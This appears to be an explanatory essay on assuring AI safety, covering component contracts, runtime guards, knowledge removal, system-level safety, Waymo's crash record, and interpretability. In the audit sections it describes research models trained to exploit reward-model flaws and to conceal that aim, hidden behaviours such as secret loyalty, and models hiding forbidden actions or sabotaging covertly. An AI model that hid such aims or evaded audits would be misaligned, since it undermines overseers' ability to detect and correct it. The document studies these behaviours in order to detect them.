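When engineers can't prove anything about a component, they can still limit their testing to that component. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) present a tool for this in *ScenicProver* and try it on an emergency braking system. They divide the system into perception, control and the brakes, each with a contract. Perception must estimate the distance to the car in front to within a set margin of error. Control must call for full braking when that distance is dangerously short for the current speed. The brakes must then slow the car by a given amount.

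The perception component takes the median of three distance estimates, which come from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three estimates are within the permitted error, so the median is too, however wrong the camera is. Engineers can prove the perception contract for those conditions and use all their tests on the others.

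This can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose, for illustration, that both guarantees apply in 80% of driving, and that 300 simulated runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the tested conditions is below 1%. If engineers test only the difficult 20%, the upper limit on the whole system's failure rate is 0.2%, compared with 1% if they spread the same runs over all conditions. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees than whole-system testing gives for the same amount of computing, both for this driving system and for a drone. The guarantees are for a simulated environment, so they depend on how well the simulation matches real traffic and on whether the manufacturers are right about their sensors.

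### What end-to-end driving gave up

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) describes why many researchers have merged the parts of self-driving systems that traditionally handled perception, prediction, planning and control separately. Developers built perception software to achieve high detection scores that were only weakly related to good driving, and its simplified summaries left out information the planner needed. For instance, a box marking a parked car doesn't show that the car's door is opening.

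With separate parts, engineers could argue for the car's safety in steps. They might require perception to place every nearby vehicle to within half a metre, the planner to keep two metres from any reported vehicle, and the controls to follow the planned path to within 20 centimetres. Together, these requirements would keep the car at least 1.3 metres from every vehicle. As with the lane-keeping network, merging the parts removes these requirements, so engineers can no longer conclude from good perception that the plan is safe.

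Modern end-to-end systems still keep some internal structure. UniAD, an influential design, detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts movements, but its designers organised all of these tasks around the final plan. Engineers can compare its map with the real road, but a correct map is weaker evidence than it used to be, because joint training doesn't guarantee that the plan depends on the map in the way a person would expect.

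Many common tests of driving networks compare the network's planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. Guan and colleagues consider this limited evidence, because a car that drifts from the human's path enters situations that were rare in its training, where it may make further errors. They list runtime safety assurance among the field's open problems. Driving records can provide evidence about the whole car, but they don't explain why it is safe.

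A runtime envelope restores part of the old argument. The envelope is a set of limits that conventional software enforces while the car drives, such as keeping enough room to brake. It works better if the network outputs a path for the next few seconds rather than only a steering angle, because the software can then check the whole manoeuvre before it begins. Engineers can verify this software much as they would have verified the final stages of the old design.

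The envelope still depends on accurate information about where the obstacles are. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. A perfect check on the car's planned path would not have helped if it relied on the same description of the scene. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements on this basis.

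| Arrangement | Can engineers assure it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional guard with its own simple sensing | Yes | It responds crudely, for example by braking hard, and covers few hazards |
| Guard that uses the network's own picture of the scene | No | It misses whatever the network misses |
| Guard that uses a picture built by two different perception networks | Weakly | Both networks may fail on the same difficult scene |
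| The same guard, with a conventional one behind it | Yes, because of the conventional guard | The last line of defence is still crude |

Bloomfield and Rushby favour the last arrangement, which resembles the layers of protection in a nuclear power station. The guard with AI perception handles most problems smoothly, so the conventional one rarely has to act, but it still has to cover the hazards that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which emergency braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against side-on collisions at junctions. For now, an envelope can replace the old argument about planning and control, but it can replace the argument about perception only where simple sensing is enough.

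### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that aims to extend this kind of proof to much more capable systems. It requires a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. In the braking example, these are W, Φ and the program that checks the proof.

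The world model is the hardest part to extend. W needed only one equation for braking, but a system that runs a hospital would need a model of patients, staff and drugs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience while building a simplified version that people can analyse formally, with a measured error between the two. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions don't by themselves make a learned world model safe to plan with. An agent searching for actions that look good in the model may find the few places where the model is wrong.

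The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run the best-known programme of this kind, called Safeguarded AI. One branch was to fund a team to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose version of the method. ARIA stopped that branch shortly before applications closed. In late November, it explained that it had concluded from the last four or five leading models that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without its help (ARIA, 2025). It moved its effort to the programme's software tools, which it expects to apply first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to start because people designed the programs and chips and can often state exactly what they should do.

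### Assistants without a specification

The main objection to guards is that an assistant that answers letters, writes software and gives advice has no such statement of what it should do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) concede much of this in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They write that it is not easy to specify correctness, or to check for it, in AI that can do almost any work a person does at a computer. Some harms also come from the system working well, as when it helps someone make a weapon.

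They reply that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", and so should write specifications for the application rather than the model. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant only to book business travel. Conventional software can refuse any booking over £500, any date that doesn't match the request and any payment to an unknown account. It can't judge whether the hotel is pleasant, but that doesn't need a safety guarantee.

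Some work is also much easier to check than to do. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier report describes language models that translate written requirements into formal logic. A conventional tool analyses the translation and sends any errors back to the model for another attempt. This check doesn't depend on how the model produced the translation. The tool can show that the formal requirements are consistent, but not that they express what the customer meant.

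In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) would restrict the model's role further. In their design for vehicles and robots, large general-purpose models turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects, positions and uncertainties, and propose plans, but never control the machine directly. Conventional components check the plans against contracts, and a Simplex layer can override the result. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that noise and unfamiliar conditions will also cause errors in the explicit description.

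A contract general enough for every use of an AI assistant would be hard to enforce. Anthropic's early constitution for its Claude models, for example, included an instruction to choose the less harmful response. Anthropic used this instruction in training, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would want an assured external guard to enforce it. That guard would have to work out who might suffer harm and how, so it would need its own AI model, which would be about as hard to assure as the assistant.

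The replies are convincing where developers are willing to narrow what a system has to do, but much of the appeal of a general assistant is that developers don't have to narrow it.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Guards leave the network as opaque as before. Some researchers instead change the training so that the network is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) remove most of the network's connections. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand. When each neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread a computation across many neurons, which discourages the overlapping features of superposition.

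Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, freezing every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

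One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. The components involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. This is close to Simon's picture of parts that interact weakly with their surroundings.

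Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list, which determines how many brackets the model closes. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give only 0.02. They tried long nested lists, and the model did close them wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers had predicted the failures before seeing them, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit.

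Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way, and hope instead to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two. In an early test, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change into an ordinary one, which then became much more likely to use the other mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

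Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, suggest building the restriction into the hardware. Current chips move huge amounts of data between distant parts of a network, so nothing in training favours keeping related computations together. On hardware with less communication and more capable individual units, designers would have to use more local models. They argue by analogy with models such as decision trees, which are easier to follow than neural networks and compete well with them on small tabular datasets, but not on images or language. Seet and colleagues also point to a method that penalises long connections during training, which made networks more modular with a slight loss of performance, though only on small tasks. They doubt that companies would accept worse performance for interpretability alone, and hope that lower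 energy use would persuade them.

### Confining a capability to one place

A less demanding approach leaves most of the network alone and puts one capability in its own region. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) restricts which weights each training example can change, based on the example's label. If texts about viruses can change only one region of the network, knowledge about viruses should collect there, and developers can delete it later.

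Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the pictures. They directed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate network given only the last 16 numbers learned to reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

Developers could instead leave the dangerous texts out of the training data. The argument for routing is that labels are never complete, and without routing the whole network would learn from an unlabelled text about viruses. With routing, much of that knowledge seems to collect in the intended region, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one language model, they directed only the word "California" to a particular dimension, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with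 it too. A likely reason is that a region that already helps with a subject receives most of the changes from further examples of it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They set aside some neurons and attention heads for biology and treated each text according to its label.

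| Label | What runs | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The whole network | Only the biology region |
| Not biology | Everything except the biology region | Everything except the biology region |
| Uncertain | The whole network | The whole network |

At the same level of general ability, deleting the region removed more biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data. Reaching a given level of general ability took about 6% more compute. The removal was also hard to undo. The model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the level of an ordinary model, compared with 13 million for a standard method that removes knowledge after training.

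*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) reports the largest test so far, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers added four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. In the main experiments, on models with 800 million parameters, a training text on one of these subjects always changed the matching module but changed the shared weights only half the time. A developer can switch any combination of modules on or off, so one training run yields 16 different models.

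Roland and colleagues score a model on a subject by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 matches the fully trained model, and lower scores on a removed subject mean better removal. Scores don't fall to zero, because even a model that has never seen virology can predict most of the ordinary words in a virology paper. With complete labels, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering, which means training a separate model on data that excludes the subject. Using modules to produce the five versions they compared took a fifth of the total training compute. With half the labels missing, the average score on removed subjects was 0.60 for the modules and 0.85 for filtering. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters of the MLP layers, and switching on all four didn't weaken the model's performance on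 virology.

Removal worked better in larger models, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They gave their simulated attackers only about half a million word fragments for restoring a removed subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

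For a safety case, this is a way to build an inability argument into the model instead of hoping that tests will support one. It suits subjects that people can recognise in a text. Cloud and colleagues would also like to confine a capacity for deception, but their evidence about behaviour comes from a simple game. In the game, an agent moves to two kinds of square, and they could steer it by deleting the module for one kind. Some subjects may also be hard to separate. Making a vaccine requires some of the same knowledge as making a biological weapon, and Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

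## The case for judging the system as a whole

A system's components can all work as designed and still cause an accident together. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who has spent much of her career on such accidents, argues that safety is a property of the whole system. People who check its components one at a time can therefore miss a danger even if every check is correct.

### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

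In December 1999 NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander as it descended. No data from the descent reached Earth, so the cause is not known for certain. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of one of Leveson's papers, describes the best guess.

The lander travelled with its legs folded and opened them on the way down. Sensors in the legs signalled contact with the ground so that the software could shut down the descent engines. Engineers knew that opening the legs could also produce a brief false signal, but the software's requirements didn't mention this. The software apparently treated the false signal as a landing and stopped the engines about 40 metres above the surface. An object dropped from that height on Mars reaches more than 60 kilometres an hour, even if it starts from a standstill.

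The sensors behaved as engineers expected, the engines stopped on command, and the software met its requirements. Complete traceability links would not have exposed the fault, because no requirement covered false signals. A backup computer running the same software would not have helped either, because it would have stopped the engines at the same moment.

A defender of contracts can reply that the engineers specified the connection between sensors and software badly. If the sensors' datasheet had listed the false signal, and the software's contract had stated its assumption that a signal always means contact with the ground, a designer could have seen the conflict on paper. That is true, but somebody has to write the assumption down, and engineers often don't notice they are making one.

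### Constraints on the whole

The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson as saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". She blames the growing complexity of interactions between components, which software makes worse, and wants engineers to treat safety as a problem of control instead of failure. She set out this approach in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed it at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

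In her method, engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint on the whole system, such as "the engines must not stop before the lander is on the ground". Then they draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive information about the results. For every command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, give it at all, give it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

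Engineers applying the method to the lander would quickly come to the shutdown command, which is dangerous at any point during the descent. They would ask what could make the software register a landing that hadn't happened. The software relies on the leg sensors, so they would ask when a sensor might signal without touching the ground, and anyone who knew about the false signal would have a reason to mention it. A controller can also be a person. A manager who approves a launch is giving a command based on reports that may be wrong.

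Engineers who use this method still divide the problem, because they eventually assign constraints to particular components. But they begin with the hazards to the whole system, much as the York engineers do in their BIG argument. They also need a list of commands short enough to work through. A lander has such a list, but an AI assistant can output almost any text, so people need other evidence about the whole system. That evidence might come from the assistant's record in use, an audit, a reading of its internal activity or a mathematical analysis.

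### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a system with a rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

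The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For a failure rate of 1%, the exact answer is 299 trials and the rule gives 300. If one trial fails, testers need about 4.7/*p* trials in total to reach the same conclusion.

By this rule, the fictional RobotCorp would need 30,000 harmless three-month deployments of its coding agent, or 7,500 years of operation, to show from experience alone that it had met its limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm.

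Driving is a better case, because a fleet of cars accumulates miles quickly. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show its cars are no more deadly than ordinary traffic, and 1.25 billion to show they are five times safer.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has reached the lower of those distances. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the mileage would be barely enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. Injuries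 are much more common, so the same mileage supports much firmer conclusions about them.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That amounts to roughly 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be luck. The advantage varied by city. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco.

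This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads the record covers. Collecting it didn't require anyone to explain how the cars perceive or plan. It also reflects interactions that tests of each component might miss, including those between the software and the remote staff who help cars in difficulty.

In November 2026, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and in a separate incident one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It had already paused them once that year, after similar incidents in May, and gradually resumed them from late July after making corrections. State regulators said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite those corrections.

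Waymo had offered freeway rides to passengers in California for only about a year, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 areas. A driving record gives the most evidence about the conditions that account for most of its miles. If one mile in 100,000 ran through an active freeway closure (an invented figure), 270 million miles would include only 2,700 miles of closures. A perfect record over those miles would show only that the failure rate in closures is below about one in 900 miles.

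The November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so an injury record could not have revealed the problem. The software also changes. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant updates make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old mileage, since the cars on the road today may differ from the ones that drove those miles.

### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

A long record of good behaviour is even weaker evidence if the system might be behaving well in order to look safe. In an alignment audit, investigators study a whole model to find out whether it is pursuing an aim its developers don't know about. They can use any method, from talking to the model to searching its training data, and don't need to explain how the rest of the model works.

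Researchers can find out whether such audits succeed only by trying them on a model whose hidden aim somebody already knows. Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the aim of pleasing reward models (the networks that score its answers during training) by exploiting their flaws, whether or not users would want this. First, they trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Next, they trained it to exploit all but five of these flaws. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its aim when asked. The finished model also exploited the remaining five flaws, which it had seen only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

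Four teams who knew nothing of this then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all identified the aim, using methods including sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed.

The game shows that people can discover a hidden aim without first reverse-engineering the whole network. It is weaker evidence about real audits, because only four teams took part and they knew there was something to find. The training data also included documents that described the flaws outright, and if an aim arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

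AI auditors can repeat the test many times. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent found the same model's aim in 13% of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) broadens the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. An auditing agent did best with tools that only sent the models many varied prompts. Tools that read a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but some that worked well when tested alone did little for the agent.

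### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, 2026) introduces a method for making internal activity readable, and so easier for investigators to use. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences, so unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has no fixed list of parts.

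It consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives *h*, the activations of one layer at one point in a text, and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor receives only *z* and tries to reproduce *h*. Training makes the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

as small as possible, where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. If the description leaves out something important about *h*, the reconstructor should have trouble recovering it.

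Both models begin as copies of the model under study, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activations it has to reproduce. A fresh copy can't interpret raw activations and writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the pair on summaries of text passages written by another model. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activations at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce those activations from the summary. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor continues to train on those descriptions. After training on summaries alone, the pair accounts for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

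The formula does not require *z* to mean what it appears to mean. The two models could develop a private code, for example by encoding information in the order of sentences. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code.

They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to the model's activations.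 "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings of the second line, although the change worked only about half the time.

The method has already helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions showed Russian appearing in the model's activity well before anything in the message suggested it, as though the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. So the researchers looked for faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

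The descriptions also contain many false statements. One named a specific historical source that the text under study never mentioned, though the text was about Korean historical records. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are statements that recur at several neighbouring points in the text. But the researchers could check only statements about the text. When a description attributes a suspicion or a plan to the model, they have nothing to compare it with directly, so they look for support from other methods.

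Partly reliable descriptions can still be useful in audits. AI auditors given them did better than those with other tools at finding the aim that Marks and colleagues had implanted. They could also succeed without seeing the training data, which removes one of the main doubts about the original game.

### Why two laboratories changed course

By then, two of the leading interpretability teams had begun to move away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind would concentrate on specific safety problems instead of complete reverse-engineering. They were disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, both their own and others'. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, which showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component, others compensate,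 which makes causal tests harder to interpret. The behaviour that worried the team most had also come to involve large models using tools over many steps, where most existing techniques struggle.

They also regretted measuring success by the accuracy of sparse autoencoders, which they spent much of their time in 2024 improving without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from a few sparse-autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, a direction they calculated from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as a sparse autoencoder.

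Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering one bet among several, without claiming it is impossible. They still find sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. But Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's old agenda as fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output will catch less. Another is that models have done real harm or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

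The team had found that it was hard to get a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and that translation into text was more tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such translations. But Lindsey cautions that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Both teams were choosing what to work on with limited time, and they expect powerful AI soon enough that slow research may come too late, so neither decision shows that networks can't be divided. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a criticism of the new approach, argues that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simple alternatives on a practical task, the methods that survive won't be the ones that produce understanding. The same critic also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given translation, and that the verbalizer may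 make up the thoughts a monitor is supposed to detect.

### Proofs about a whole model

A mathematical proof doesn't depend on translations, and it can cover every input, including those nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on small networks that find the largest number in a list (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024).

There are about 17 million possible lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so a useful proof has to be much shorter than a check of every case. Understanding how the network works makes a shorter proof possible. For example, a researcher might discover that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output. It may then be enough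 to check how much more attention the network gives to the larger of any two numbers, which takes only 4,096 comparisons.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks from 151 separate training runs. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave a better guarantee of the network's accuracy. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation objectively, since a wrong or vague one leads to a weak guarantee. The guarantee covers the whole network, but the proof relies on an analysis of the network's parts.

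The main obstacle was the noise left over once the researchers had described everything they understood. A proof must allow for the worst case. Suppose 10,000 small leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01 from the score of the right answer. Together they would change the score by 100 if they all had the same sign, but typically by only about 1 if their signs were unrelated. A right answer that leads by 5 will almost certainly stay ahead, but a proof can't establish this without also showing that the terms mostly cancel. The problem grows with depth because later layers can magnify errors. If the worst case doubles at each layer, it is about 1,000 times larger after ten layers.

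The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano runs, proposes giving up certainty to get realistic estimates. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggest treating quantities as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. They call a procedure that does this a heuristic estimator. It would estimate the total of the 10,000 terms at about 1. If a researcher then pointed out that half of the terms always have the same sign as each other, the estimate would rise to about 50.

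Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both active, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If we assume the signals are independent, we estimate that this happens on 1 input in 10,000. But if the same unusual phrase sets off both signals, the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100. To correct the estimate, an estimator needs an argument that reveals this connection. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build an estimator that uses such arguments reliably in general.

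Errors accumulate in these estimates too. To avoid running a network on every input, an estimator might summarise each layer's activations by their averages and pairwise correlations, then use that summary to calculate the next layer's. Anything the summary leaves out, such as a pattern among three neurons, is missing from every later calculation. If an error of 1% per layer compounds, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.7 after 100 layers. Estimates of rare events are affected most, because they depend on unusual combinations of activations that such a summary tends to lose.

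### Rare and unfamiliar situations

Critics object that whole-system evidence is weakest for the situations that matter most. To show that a failure happens in fewer than one conversation in a million, a company needs three million conversations without that failure. A popular assistant may have that many in a day, but somebody has to recognise each failure, and covert sabotage may look like good work. A model that misbehaves only when a particular opportunity arises would also have a perfect record until then.

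Audits have a similar weakness. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". For example, suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden aim, and an audit would find such an aim 42% of the time, the best rate that the first auditing agents achieved. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 6%. With an audit that finds such aims 95% of the time, the same result would lower the chance to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the success rate for aims that arise naturally, because researchers can measure it only on aims they implanted.

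Defenders can answer that checks on components also fail in unfamiliar situations, as they did for the Mars Polar Lander. Developers can also restrict a system to the conditions its track record covers. Waymo did this when it took its driverless cars off the freeways and kept them running on city streets. This would be much harder for a general-purpose assistant, because its users constantly bring it new kinds of work.

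ARC's researchers have looked for a way to estimate rare failures without waiting for them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to predict how often small language models would produce particular rare words. One method searched for inputs that lead to the rare word and corrected for how unusual those inputs are. Another fitted a curve to the model's scores on ordinary inputs and extended it to extreme values. Both did better than sampling inputs at random, and the search did best. But both methods require knowing precisely how likely each input is, which nobody knows for situations that have never arisen.

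## Do trained networks come apart into separate mechanisms?

If researchers knew a network's mechanisms and how they interact, they could predict what it would do in a situation that has never arisen, without knowing how likely that situation is. The parts would have to be separable as well as recognisable, so that each one works independently of the others or depends on them in known ways. Much of the early evidence on whether networks have such parts came from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, and a good deal of that evidence was discouraging.

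### What sparse autoencoders lose

One way to test an autoencoder's dictionary is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage from doing this at a single layer with one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which could do more damage.

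The usual way of reporting such tests made the results look much better. Researchers measure a model's predictions by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 2.0, deleting a layer's activations raises it to 10, and replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it only to 2.4. By a common measure, the autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss. But better models take more computing power to improve, so the remaining 0.4 may represent most of the computing power used in training. Bushnaq adds that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even nine-tenths, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda agreed in a reply, but noted that converting loss into computing power accurately is hard.

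A second difficulty is that an autoencoder can learn a noticeably different dictionary when researchers retrain it from another random starting point. This may be harmless if one dictionary has a single feature for dogs and the other has a feature for each breed. It matters more if the two dictionaries divide the same activations in incompatible ways and reconstruct them equally well, because researchers then have little reason to treat the features in either dictionary as the network's own parts.

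The practical results at Google DeepMind were also disappointing. If autoencoder features were the network's working parts, a classifier that uses the right ones should keep working when irrelevant details of the text change. But Nanda's team mostly found no such advantage on unfamiliar data.

These results are stronger evidence against the dictionaries than against separability. All of them could occur in a network with perfectly separate mechanisms if the autoencoder's features didn't match those mechanisms.

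### When other parts compensate

Researchers can test a suspected mechanism more directly by removing it and seeing how the output changes. This can mislead them because other components partly make up for the missing one, an effect called self-repair.

Suppose component A normally adds 4 to the score of the right answer and component B adds 1. If researchers remove A, B adds 4 instead of 1, so the score falls by only 1. Removing B alone also lowers it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 5, but a researcher who ran only the first two tests might conclude that neither component matters much and that removing both would lower the score by 2.

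*Hedonic Neurons* (2026) uses the mathematics of coalitions to find groups of neurons whose removal together has a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The method found such groups in language models fine-tuned to score items for ranking.

Interactions like these don't rule out separability if researchers know about them, just as an engineer can plan for a backup generator that starts when the main supply fails. But a trained network doesn't come with labels showing which components are backups, and there are too many combinations to test, since 1,000 components form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Parameter decomposition, which divides a model's weights into parts, tries to handle this by training the unimportant parts to be removable in any combination, but researchers can still find combinations whose removal ruins the output.

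### Connections that mislead

Even a perfect list of features wouldn't show how they affect one another. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) studies this problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 word fragments.

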